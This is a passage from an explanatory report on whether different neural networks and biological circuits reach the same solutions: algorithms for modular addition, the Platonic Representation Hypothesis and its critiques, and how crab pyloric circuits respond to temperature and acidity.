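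Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a general algorithm for such tasks. The network gives each element a matrix, chosen so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. Mathematicians call this assignment a group representation, a different sense of "representation" from a network's pattern of activity. For addition modulo 12, each matrix can be a rotation, because turning by 300° and then 90° is the same as turning by 30°. The Clock would then be one case of an algorithm that works for every group.

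McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Dashiell Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on rearrangements under identical conditions and found that the networks used cosets instead. In addition modulo 12, sorting the numbers by their remainder after division by 3 gives one family of cosets: {0, 3, 6, 9}, {1, 4, 7, 10} and {2, 5, 8, 11}. With cards, all the rearrangements that move the top card to second place form one coset. So researchers now disagreed about what networks learn on rearrangements as well as on addition.

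Both groups of researchers were explaining the same kind of network, and the experiments on XOR showed that more than one algorithm can fit the same evidence.

### One approximate algorithm for all of them?

McCracken and colleagues argue that the known solutions to modular addition are versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, a calculation modulo 12 can be split into one modulo 3 and one modulo 4. Take 10 plus 3 modulo 12. When divided by 3, 10 and 3 leave remainders of 1 and 0, which add up to 1, so the answer must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. When divided by 4, they leave 2 and 3, which add up to 5. That leaves a remainder of 1, so the answer must be 1, 5 or 9. The only number on both lists is 1. There is always exactly one number on both lists because 3 and 4 have no common factor other than 1.

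A network can widen the margin between the right answer and the wrong ones by using two circles. With k = 4, each step is 120°, so 1, 4, 7 and 10 all lie at the same point. With k = 3, each step is 90°, so 1, 5 and 9 share a point. If the network scores each answer on both circles with the Clock formula and adds the results, the right answer, 1, gets a score of 2, and the best wrong answers, 4 and 10, each get a score of 1. The margin is therefore 1, compared with 0.13 on a single circle with 30° steps.

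This method can't work exactly for a prime modulus such as 59, because it has no factors other than 1 and itself. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduce approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on a circle without sharing a point. One of Model A's circles had k = 17. Adding 7 to a number moves it twice around that circle and about 6° further, because 17 × 7 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1. So 45, 52, 0, 7 and 14 lie side by side, and a unit that responds most strongly to 0 responds almost as strongly to 52 and 7.

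In their model, each hidden unit in the first layer has one frequency and receives the input

cos(w(a − s)) + cos(w(b − r)),

where s and r are the numbers to which it responds most strongly. The unit's output raises or lowers the score of each answer c in proportion to cos(w(c − s − r)). It thus favours an approximate coset around s + r. Units with other frequencies favour other sets, and the right answer is the only one that they all tend to favour.

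A few frequencies are enough. McCracken and colleagues treat the total score of answer c, with m randomly chosen frequencies k₁ to k_m, as

cos(2πk₁(a + b − c)/n) + … + cos(2πk_m(a + b − c)/n).

For the right answer every term is 1, so the total is m. For a wrong answer, some terms are usually negative. They prove that with probability at least ρ the right answer beats all the others by more than δm, provided that

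m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough for n = 59 and nine for n = 5,900. The number needed grows with the logarithm of n, and so does the largest number of factors the exact theorem could split n into.

The evidence comes from transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers, trained under many settings and with both prime and composite moduli. Sine waves fitted the inputs to first-layer units well, and under many of these settings McCracken and colleagues could replace the units with the fitted waves without lowering accuracy. In networks with trainable embeddings, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus n. When n was 66, which has exact cosets, the networks favoured frequencies that correspond to them.

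One exception is a network with one hidden layer that has a separate input for each number instead of trainable embeddings. It learns roughly n/2 frequencies rather than log n. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a layer or trainable embeddings greatly reduced the number of frequencies, but don't know why. Deeper transformers are another exception, because their later layers also contained waves that depend directly on a + b. The link to rearrangements depends on Stander's findings, because McCracken and colleagues trained networks only on modular addition. They conjecture that universality holds across all groups.

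A more basic concern is that the account may rule out little. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every sinusoidal function satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets. For example, a unit on the k = 17 circle that peaks at 0 has a positive wave for 29 of the 59 numbers, so its "approximate coset" can contain nearly half of them. Once we know that the units are sinusoidal, saying that they respond to approximate cosets adds little evidence.

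### Are the units sinusoidal, and does the Clock exist?

Later work has tested both whether the learned weights are sinusoidal and how the Clock and the Pizza differ. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer to add modulo 97. Their input weights were close to square waves, jumping between a high and a low value, with intermediate values only near the jumps. A sine wave can account for about 81 per cent of the variation in a perfect square wave, so it can fit the weights well even when they are not sinusoidal.

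Both shapes can solve the task. Swaroop proves that networks built from either become perfectly accurate as they get wider, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a similar result for cosine weights. Swaroop's networks with 256 hidden units scored 98.5 per cent with square input waves and cosine output weights, and 97.9 per cent with cosines throughout. This is consistent with the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem account, because a unit with square waves also responds most strongly to an approximate coset, with sharper edges. But mathematical results about sinusoids don't automatically apply to networks with square waves.

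Networks with tanh units instead of ReLUs are a harder case. In the ReLU networks, each unit's output wave peaked at the sum of the peaks of its two input waves, like s + r in the formula above. In the tanh networks, it peaked either at that sum or half a turn away. When Swaroop replaced the learned weights with ideal waves of the same frequencies and peaks, the ReLU networks stayed almost perfectly accurate, but the tanh networks' accuracy fell to under 1 per cent. He concludes that the tanh networks' algorithm is "somewhat different".

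The same replacement revealed an algorithm in networks that could not do the task. When Swaroop trained a network with wrong answers for 30 per cent of the sums, it got only 0.4 per cent of new sums right. Networks built from its frequencies and peaks got 95.8 per cent right. The same procedure applied to random weights gave only chance accuracy, so the procedure alone doesn't explain the result. Two networks can therefore contain much the same algorithm but behave very differently, because other weights in one of them interfere with it.

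Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, largely the same team that proposed the universal algorithm, go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) and argue that the Clock does not arise naturally. Their argument concerns s and r, the two numbers to which a first-layer unit responds most strongly. If s and r are equal in every unit, the layer's inputs depend only on the midpoint of the two embeddings, as in the Pizza, and form a disc. If s and r are independent, the inputs preserve both points and form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The disc merges the pairs (10, 4) and (11, 5), which the torus keeps distinct. Neither case produces the Clock's circle at this stage.

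Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then looked at hundreds of trained networks. Most networks with constant attention and most with ordinary attention formed discs, as did a supposed Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. Networks that received the two embeddings side by side, without attention, formed tori. Because a disc is a flattened torus, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count both as ways of carrying out the same mapping from pairs of numbers to a circle of answers.

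Their own measurements still show a difference between the two kinds of attention. They used a statistic that is zero when two populations have the same distribution. It was about 0.03 for the inputs to which units responded most strongly, but 0.78 for gradient symmetry, which they label a "very strong difference". They also found that some units in the networks with ordinary attention depended directly on a + b, as if attention were doing a little multiplication. The pure Clock may be rare, but Zhong and colleagues seem to have found a real difference, perhaps one of degree. Individual networks of the two kinds overlap on both original measures.

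### How many algorithms are there?

The answer depends on which differences count. If the choice of frequencies counts, networks that use different frequencies run different algorithms. That seems too strict, since for a prime modulus, renumbering the inputs turns any frequency into any other. If only the sequence of steps counts, the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms, because the Clock multiplies coordinates and the Pizza averages points. They are the same algorithm if the only requirement is to combine evidence from several approximate cosets.

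McCracken and colleagues compare their scheme to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. In an appendix they place it at Marr's computational level, which describes what a system does and why. Zhong and colleagues compared intermediate steps, which belong to Marr's algorithmic level, so to that extent both groups can be right. The column adder and the counter from earlier in this report also share the general strategy of breaking an addition into smaller ones, but few people would call them the same algorithm.

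Each description also predicts something the others don't. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem predicts how the number of frequencies should grow with n, but not which sums will be difficult for a network. That depends on whether the network averages its inputs. If it does and has only a few circles, its errors should be concentrated among numbers that lie nearly opposite each other on those circles.

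## Are large AI models converging on one representation of the world?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained with different objectives on different kinds of data are converging on one shared statistical model of reality, and that larger and more capable models have come closer to it. This might seem surprising, because large AI models learn from billions of images or much of the text on the internet, while the networks that learned modular addition had one small task each.

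The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from the shadows that objects cast on a wall. A photograph of a running dog and the sentence "a dog is running" would be two shadows of the same event. A vision model receives only images and a language model only text, but both might form similar representations of the world that produced them.

Researchers were studying this question before the idea was named the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) cites a 2015 study by Li and colleagues for the finding that networks with different starting weights often develop similar features. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues described an "Anna Karenina scenario", in which all successful networks represent the world alike. Huh and colleagues add that this shared representation is a model of the world behind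 the data.

### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues describe a representation by its similarity matrix (the table of dot products introduced earlier), which they call a kernel. This lets them compare a vision model with a language model even though the two can't take the same input. They give images to the vision model and the matching captions to the language model, and each model yields a table with one row and one column per captioned image.

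To compare the tables, they take each input in turn and list its k nearest neighbours in each model. The share of neighbours that appears on both lists, averaged over all the inputs, is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. As an example, suppose that two models each place six captioned images along a line:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Lorry | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision model | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
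| Language model | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

If k is 1, every input has the same nearest neighbour in both models, and the score is 1. If k is 2, the cat's neighbours are the dog and the car in the vision model but the dog and the lorry in the language model. Each of the other five inputs also has one of its two neighbours in common between the models, so the score is 0.5. If k is 5, the score is 1 for any two models, because each list contains all the other inputs. With n inputs, two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.2 here for k = 1 and 0.4 for k = 2.

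Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with one another. Those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had more similar representations than those that did badly. The researchers then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each pair of models, they used the layers that matched best and measured how many of each item's 10 nearest neighbours the two models shared. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models. Language models that aligned better with vision models also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

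The highest score was only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 shared neighbours by chance. So the models are clearly related, but most of their neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or real differences.

### Why might representations converge?

Huh and colleagues propose three pressures towards convergence. The first is the number of tasks. As in the contravariance principle, fewer representations work for a model that can do more tasks. The second is capacity. If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to approximate it. The third is a bias towards simplicity. A larger network can fit the same data in more ways, but training tends to find simple fits, and they suggest that this tendency grows with network size.

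Convergence probably depends largely on the bias in training, because networks can compute the same function with very different hidden activity. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) analyses a kind of linear network that can converge perfectly, although most of its best solutions are not "platonic", so training has to pick out the ones that are. Larger networks also don't always align better. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports a text network with only 109 million parameters that aligned with vision models better than every language model in the comparison. Its training on texts that accompany images presumably helped.

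Huh and colleagues also propose a mathematical candidate for the shared representation. They imagine a world of separate events in which each kind of data records every event in its own code and loses nothing. A contrastive learner sees pairs of observations and learns to distinguish those that occurred close together from random pairs. It does best when the dot product of the patterns for observations a and b equals, up to a constant,

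log [P(a | b) / P(a)].

Here P(a) is how often a occurs overall, and P(a | b) is how often it occurs near b. If the sea makes up 10 per cent of all observations but 80 per cent of those near a beach, the value is log 8, or about 2.1. Replacing every view of the sea with the word "sea", and every view of a beach with the word "beach", changes none of these frequencies. A learner trained on the words would therefore learn the same similarity matrix as one trained on the views.

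Real images and texts don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues mention that words may not capture the experience of a total solar eclipse, and that "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to draw. They suggest that models can align only as far as their data contain the same information. In their preliminary test, more detailed captions raised alignment.

"Reality" may also be too strong a word for what the models converge on. *Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence of convergence but objects that the mathematics covers only relations between observations, and that the endpoint it describes is a statistic about which observations occur together. People photograph and write about sunsets far more than car parks, so two models that both reflected this would have converged partly on human habits.

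### How much similarity arises by chance?

A similarity score means little unless one knows what unrelated networks would score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that, on several common measures, unrelated networks score well above zero, and their scores rise with network size.

One such measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). It subtracts each model's average pattern from its activity, computes the two similarity matrices, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. It then divides by the overall size of each matrix, so that identical matrices score 1. Every input has the same nearest neighbour in both models in the table above, but their CKA is only about 0.25 because the three pairs are positioned differently in each model.

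CKA rises with width, the number of units in a layer. Random patterns in a wide layer are nearly orthogonal, so each input resembles only itself. The similarity matrices of two such layers therefore both have large entries on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, which raises their CKA. For n inputs and two layers of d independent random units, the expected CKA is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.16 for 200 units and 0.89 for 8,192. The units of real networks are correlated, which lowers these figures, but CKA still rises with width. The chance level of the mutual nearest-neighbour score doesn't depend on width.

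Depth adds a second problem, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Suppose each pair had an independent 1 per cent chance of passing some threshold by luck. Two networks with 10 layers each have 100 pairs, and the chance that at least one passes is 63 per cent. With 40 layers each, at least one pair is almost certain to pass. Neighbouring layers resemble one another, so the real effect is smaller, but deeper networks still have more chances to match by accident.

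Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling the data:

1. They compute the score in the usual way, including the search for the best pair of layers.
2. They shuffle the captions so that images and captions no longer correspond, using the same shuffle in every layer, and repeat the whole search.
3. After 200 shuffles, they rank all 201 scores, including the real one, and take the 191st from the bottom as the threshold τ.
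4. If the real score s is above τ, the corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ). Otherwise it is zero.

A raw score of 0.6 thus becomes 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5, but 0.56 if the threshold is 0.1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the Wikipedia images. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the mutual nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA sensitive only to distances between nearby inputs showed no alignment after correction, so the models seem to agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Aristotle's work on relations.

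A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, and the correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the CKA trend can disappear because the correction is applied to a maximum over layers. The chance level of that maximum is higher for models whose activity varies in more directions, so the correction lowers their scores more. In the first LLaMA family of language models, it turned a trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared models at a fixed depth, halfway through or at the last layer, the corrected CKA trend kept its original sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

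Others have looked for global agreement that does not depend on exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. In the six-image example, the two models' trees share three of their five links: cat to dog, car to lorry and apple to pear. These are the links between nearest neighbours, which the simpler score already counts. Shi and colleagues found much the same in real vision and language models, where about 88 per cent of the shared links were between nearest neighbours.

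### From a thousand images to millions

Two models can also pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. If a collection contains only two cars, each will probably be the other's nearest neighbour in any competent model. With millions of images to choose from, a vision model might pick a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model picks a caption that names the same make. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters.

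The vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA scored 0.135 for shared nearest neighbours on 1,024 captioned images with k = 10. On 15 million, the score fell to 0.008, or fewer than one shared neighbour in a hundred. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on collections of a million or more, so a large collection does not rule out agreement.

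When k, the number of neighbours compared, grew with the collection, at 1 per cent of its size, the score for vision and language stayed stable. The original test used almost the same proportion, ten neighbours out of 1,024. In a collection of 15 million, 1 per cent is 150,000 neighbours. That many can cover a broad category such as vehicles, but comparing them shows little about which vehicles are most alike. Shi and colleagues likewise attribute at least part of the collapse to the fact that a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances in a larger collection. With a fixed k, scores at different collection sizes therefore measure agreement at different levels of detail, and the models agree at the coarse level.

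Koepke and colleagues also used ImageNet, whose photographs are sorted into classes. They measured agreement with CKA, which mostly reflects the few directions in which activity varies most, and with the rank correlation between the two models' lists of distances. Agreement between a vision model and a language model was 83 to 92 per cent as high as between two vision models when measured with CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent as high when measured with rank correlation. Keeping only the three strongest directions in each model gave a rank correlation of 0.75, and adding the rest lowered it to 0.55. Each kind of model ordered the weaker directions consistently, so they were not just noise.

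Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap. Agreement rose with longer captions but stalled between 100 and 250 words. Koepke and colleagues compare the models to animals with different *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a species perceives it. For example, a tick and a bat can live in the same wood, but the tick perceives largely warmth and the bat largely echoes.

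The prediction that stronger language models will align better with vision has had mixed results. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including some stronger than those in the original study. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, these stronger models did not continue the original trend, and the old trend line predicted their alignment less accurately than their average did. On two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued.

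In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, scores on a general knowledge test had a correlation of 0.46 with alignment on the Wikipedia images. The correlation was 0.66 on a set with careful, detailed captions written by people, and still 0.59 after the researchers shortened those captions to a tenth of their length. Mathematical ability showed no significant correlation with alignment. These tests used 1,024 images and ten neighbours, so they support the trend only for coarse structure.

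Herbst and colleagues also provide comparisons that help interpret the scores. With clean captions, separately trained vision and language models could score above 0.3. That is higher than the score for CLIP's image and text networks, which were trained together to match pictures with captions, but well below the roughly 0.5 that two models of the same kind reach. The type of data a model is trained on therefore makes a considerable difference even at the coarse scale.

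Phillip Isola, the senior author of the original hypothesis, and his co-authors do not seem to have published a formal reply to either critique. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), which appeared before both critiques, Isola argued that commonalities between models explain more than their differences do. Alexei Efros, who had advised three of the four original authors and later co-wrote the study with Koepke, thought the differences more revealing. According to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), Gröger's team contacted the original authors before publishing, and Brbić described their response as "very constructive". Koepke and colleagues thank Isola for discussing their disagreements openly.

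### Similar representations and similar computation

A similarity score compares networks' patterns of activity but doesn't measure how the networks use them. The column adder and the counter from the start of this report might represent 38, 27 and 65 in exactly the same way and still add 38 and 27 by different steps. To find out whether two models can use the same representation, researchers have to put one model's activity into the other.

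In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another through a simple trained connection, a method called model stitching. The combined network could still perform well. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. Other researchers later connected a vision model to a language model through a single linear map, and the combination could caption images and answer questions about them.

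In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether hidden activity from one language model could be used in another, with 12 models from eight families. For example, one model reads "The capital of Germany is" and would normally answer "Berlin". The researchers take another model's activity at the word "France", rotate and rescale it, and substitute it for the first model's activity at "Germany". If the transfer works, the answer changes to "Paris". It worked in a median of 41 per cent of cases, compared with 55 per cent when they used the first model's own activity for "France", so most of the failures were not due to differences between models.

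A rotation with one overall change of scale preserves all relative distances, so language models seem to share more than neighbourhoods, at least in their representations of these facts. More flexible maps rarely did better. A rotation also avoids the problem Sutter and colleagues found with complicated translations, because it can't retrieve the capital of France and the receiving model must do so.

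The experiment transfers a model's whole state at one word, which may combine many features, so it doesn't show that individual features match across the two language models. There is some evidence of such matches in vision models. In 2023, Dravid and colleagues reported "Rosetta neurons", single units that respond to the same visual patterns in different networks. A successful transfer also shows that one model's steps for finding the capital can start from what the other model provides, but not that both models would use the same steps.

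Models can also agree in function when their representations do not align. Koepke and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 that found this, as one would expect from Braun and colleagues' analysis of linear networks.

### Are the shared dimensions also found in brains?

Huh and colleagues suggest that brains and networks may have similar representations because they face the same problem of extracting structure from images and sounds. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) infers from this that models should match brain activity better if they are larger, are trained on more tasks, or handle several kinds of data instead of one.

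In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Hebart (2026) looked at which parts of a representation networks share. He broke down the similarities between objects in 162 vision models into a small number of dimensions and estimated how often each dimension reappeared in other models. The widely shared dimensions were easier to interpret and more strongly reflected the meaning of an image than those peculiar to one model. Models with more of the shared dimensions also better predicted activity in the macaque's inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects, and people's judgments of which objects are similar.

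This fits the idea that networks and primates converge on some of the same dimensions, though monkey recordings and human judgements are only indirect evidence about human visual cortex. It fits the proposed causes of convergence less well, because differences in size, performance, architecture, objective and training data did not explain which dimensions became universal. Huh and colleagues expect size and competence to drive convergence. Their view may still be compatible with this result, since the average similarity between models can rise without any one dimension becoming more common.

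Huh and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems could resemble people because researchers often design them to imitate human performance, even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. A match between a network and a brain also leaves open what a shared dimension represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises this as the disjunction problem from the philosophy of mind. If a dimension is high for both dogs and shaggy rugs, it might represent dogs and sometimes misfire, or it might represent fur or "dog or rug". Finding the same dimension in a hundred networks and a monkey would not show which of these it represents.

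## Do systems that behave alike still do so when conditions change?

A pendulum clock and a quartz watch keep the same time on a shelf but not on a ship in rough seas. Similarly, a finding that two circuits or networks behave alike holds only for the conditions tested. Changing those conditions can reveal an internal difference without direct inspection. This is useful for studying crab neurons, whose conductances are hard to measure, and networks whose algorithms nobody has worked out.

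### How a crab's rhythm survives warming

Crabs are cold-blooded, and in shallow water *Cancer borealis* can experience temperatures from 8°C to 24°C within one summer day. Warming speeds up almost every process in a neuron, but not by the same amount. Biologists describe the effect with a number called Q₁₀, the factor by which a rate increases when the temperature rises by 10°C. If the rate is R₀ at temperature T₀, then at temperature T it is

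R = R₀ × Q₁₀^((T − T₀)/10).

Suppose that two opposing processes balance at 7°C, and one has a Q₁₀ of 2 and the other a Q₁₀ of 3. At 23°C the second is 1.9 times as strong as the first, and at 31°C it is 2.6 times as strong. One might expect a rhythm that depends on many such balances to break down quickly as the temperature rises.

In *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern*, Tang, Goeritz and colleagues (2010) warmed the isolated stomatogastric nervous systems of seven crabs from 7°C to 23°C. The pyloric rhythm sped up about fourfold, from 0.7 to 2.9 cycles per second, but each neuron kept firing at almost the same phase of the cycle. The underlying currents changed with temperature. The inhibitory current into the LP neuron had a Q₁₀ (the factor of change per 10°C rise) of 2.3, and the two currents that help to time LP's rebound had Q₁₀ values between 1.9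 and 3.8. One of these two currents hastens the rebound and the other delays it, so the effects of their growth partly cancel out.

The current that speeds up the rebound flows through the channels that open at low voltage. In *Ih Block Reveals Separation of Timescales in Pyloric Rhythm Response*, Schapiro, Rittenberg and colleagues (2024) blocked this current and found that LP's phases, which normally stay constant between 11°C and 21°C, shifted as the temperature rose.

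Simulations by Tang and colleagues show that neurons don't tolerate warming automatically. They built 1,270 model neurons with different conductances, all of which fired in bursts at 23.5°C, and gave every channel's opening and closing rates a Q₁₀ of 2. When they simulated these neurons at temperatures down to 7°C, only 60.5 per cent burst at every temperature and burst faster with each increase. One neuron switched from steady firing at 7°C to bursts at 11°C, back to steady firing at 15°C and back to bursts at 19°C. Many sets of conductances that are equivalent at one temperature are therefore not equivalent at another, and an animal that needs its rhythm as the temperature changes through the day has fewer solutions available than the simulations at a single temperature suggested.

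Testing how model circuits respond to drugs and neuromodulators also rules out some of them. In *Does reliable neuromodulation require that neuronal network parameters are tightly regulated?*, Vargas and Prinz (2007) took the 452,516 successful model circuits from 2004 and simulated the effects of dopamine and of a drug that blocks one potassium current. Only some of the circuits responded as the real one does, and those still differed widely in some of their conductances and synapses.

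### Different crabs fail in different ways

To find out what happens beyond the normal range, Tang, Taylor and colleagues (2012), in *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes*, kept 32 crabs in tanks for at least three weeks, 11 of them at 7°C, 9 at 11°C and 12 at 19°C. They then warmed the dissected nervous systems in steps of 4°C, up to 31°C. Between 7°C and 23°C, the three groups had nearly the same rhythm. Above 23°C, some circuits kept working all the way to 31°C, but many failed, and they did so in several ways:

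- The normal rhythm broke off at intervals, with PD and LP silent and PY firing continuously.
- The circuit fired in irregular bouts, like those of a circuit that has lost its neuromodulators.
- PD and PY kept bursting in time while LP was almost silent.
- PD and LP fell almost silent while PY fired without pause.

Tang and colleagues argue that circuits with similar parameters should fail in similar ways, so the variety of failures is evidence that the parameters differ. Heat damage is an unlikely explanation, because every circuit recovered when it cooled to 11°C. They also heated one circuit to 31°C twice, with a period at 27°C in between. It failed in a very similar way both times, as one would expect if how it failed depended on the circuit and not on chance.

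The argument is indirect, because they recorded the neurons' activity but did not measure the same animals' conductances. Two circuits could also fail differently because their channels have different Q₁₀ values. The 2010 study presents it as a naive expectation that Q₁₀ should vary less between animals than the number of channels does, since Q₁₀ depends largely on the structure of the channel protein. The statistical evidence is also mixed, because at high temperatures the timing between some pairs of neurons became significantly more variable across animals in the cold and warm groups, but not in the group kept at 11°C.

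Parts of the circuit show the same pattern in isolation. Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, used drugs to isolate the pacemaker neurons. As they warmed to 23°C, these neurons sped up as the whole circuit does. Above 23°C, some kept speeding up, some slowed down and many stopped. Marder, Haddad and colleagues (2015), in *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?*, report similar results for 15 LP neurons that had lost most of their inputs. Most fired faster as they warmed to 23°C, but many slowed or fell silent at higher temperatures.

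An animal's history affects the range of temperatures its circuits can tolerate. In the 2012 experiments, circuits from crabs kept at 7°C had less regular rhythms at 31°C than circuits from crabs kept in warmer water, although all the groups behaved alike at ordinary temperatures. An unusually warm winter had a larger effect. In the winter of 2011–12, the sea where the laboratory's crabs came from was 6°C to 8°C warmer than usual. Marder and colleagues tested four crabs from that winter, and their rhythms lasted until 36°C or 37°C, higher than in any crab the laboratory had tested before. The rhythm's speed was normal at low temperatures, so the change could be detected only by heating the circuits.

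### Acid, heat and both together

Acidity also affects many ion channels. In *Two central pattern generators from the crab, Cancer borealis, respond robustly*, Haley, Hampton and Marder (2018) exposed 15 stomatogastric nervous systems to saline with a pH between 5.5 and 10.4, starting each time from the usual 7.8. The rhythm was generally robust from pH 6.1 to 8.8, about a 500-fold range in hydrogen ion concentration. The animals differed at the extremes. For example, two circuits both nearly or completely stopped at pH 5.5, but at pH 10.4 one had a slow, weak rhythm and the other had a strong one.

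Here the circuits differed mainly in how much disturbance they could tolerate before failing. They often failed in the same order: some bursts lost spikes, then whole neurons dropped out of the rhythm, and then the circuit fell silent. A disturbance can therefore reveal that circuits differ even when they fail in the same way.

A circuit that withstands heat and acid separately might still fail when it faces both at once, so testing them separately can also give a misleading idea of the range of conditions it tolerates. Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024), in *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, warmed the circuits of 29 crabs, with 15 in normal saline, 8 in acid (about pH 6.25) and 6 in base (about pH 10). From 11°C to 25°C, the phases did not differ significantly between the groups. But all 15 circuits in normal saline kept a strong rhythm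 at least 95 per cent of the time at every temperature tested below 25°C, while at 23°C two of the eight in acid and two of the six in base did not.

### Working back from failures to conductances

If circuits fail differently because their conductances differ, researchers may be able to infer something about the conductances from the failures. In *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* (2020), Sebastian Onasch and Julijana Gjorgjieva tried this in simulations, where they knew every conductance and could check the inference. They used 7,690 circuits, each with two neurons that inhibit each other and fire in turn. Each neuron had seven adjustable conductances, drawn at random. In every circuit, the second neuron started its burst almost exactly half a cycle after the first.

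They then disturbed one conductance in one of the neurons, moving it in 15 steps either down to zero or up to double its value. At each step they scored the circuit's timing from 1 (unchanged) to 0 (very different, or one neuron silent). The average of the 15 scores is the circuit's stability to that disturbance. For example, if the timing stays exactly the same for nine steps and a neuron is silent for the remaining six, the stability is 9/15, or 0.6.

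Circuits that had behaved alike responded differently when their conductances changed. Most withstood an increase in a fast calcium conductance, and most failed when they lost the conductance that opens at low voltage, which the neurons need to escape inhibition. The effect of lowering a slow calcium conductance ranged from none to severe across circuits. The neuron that fell silent was often not the one whose conductance had changed, so the site of a failure can be a poor guide to its cause.

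For each disturbance, Onasch and Gjorgjieva next trained a simple statistical classifier that used all the conductances to tell the most stable fifth of the circuits from the least stable fifth. The classifiers were right between 67 and 91 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A neuron with a lot of the fast calcium conductance tended to make its circuit more sensitive to a loss of fast potassium conductance but less sensitive to a loss of the low-voltage conductance. If a circuit survived losing the low-voltage conductance but not the fast potassium conductance, an experimenter would have some reason to suspect a high calcium conductance.

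This result is probabilistic and depends on the model. The classifiers were given only the extreme cases, and the simulated conductances varied independently, whereas those of real neurons are often correlated. Testing one disturbance at a time can also mislead. In nearly all the circuits, lowering the low-voltage conductance did less harm if the fast potassium conductance fell too. These two conductances rise and fall together in real pyloric neurons, so a drug or mutation that affects both may do less damage than one that affects only the low-voltage conductance.

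Fournier and colleagues compared two broad ways of disturbing a circuit in their 100 pyloric models, which all produced similar rhythms. They changed either all 27 conductances inside the cells or all seven synapses, replacing each value g with

g(1 + r),

where r is a random number between −δ and δ. When δ is 0.1, each value changes by at most 10 per cent. When δ is 1, it can end up anywhere between zero and double. For each model and each δ, they counted how many of the altered circuits still produced a pyloric rhythm.

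The greater tolerance for changes in synapses, mentioned earlier, held in all 100 models. But the models differed in how robust they were, and these differences could not be seen in their normal rhythms. If each model is a point in the solution space, two models may produce the same rhythm even though one is so close to an edge that a small change in some conductance takes it outside. Tang and colleagues had similarly suggested that living in warm water moves a crab's circuit away from the edge.

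Changing 27 values at random gives a circuit more chances to fail than changing seven. But in two of the models, Fournier and colleagues also varied just two values at a time, and pairs of synapses could still vary more than pairs of conductances within a cell without the circuit failing. The result may not extend to other circuits, because every synapse in this one is inhibitory. Strengthening an inhibitory synapse has less effect as the receiving cell approaches the voltage at which the synapse's current stops. Fournier and colleagues acknowledge that synapses might matter more in a circuit dominated by excitation.

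### Networks with the same test score

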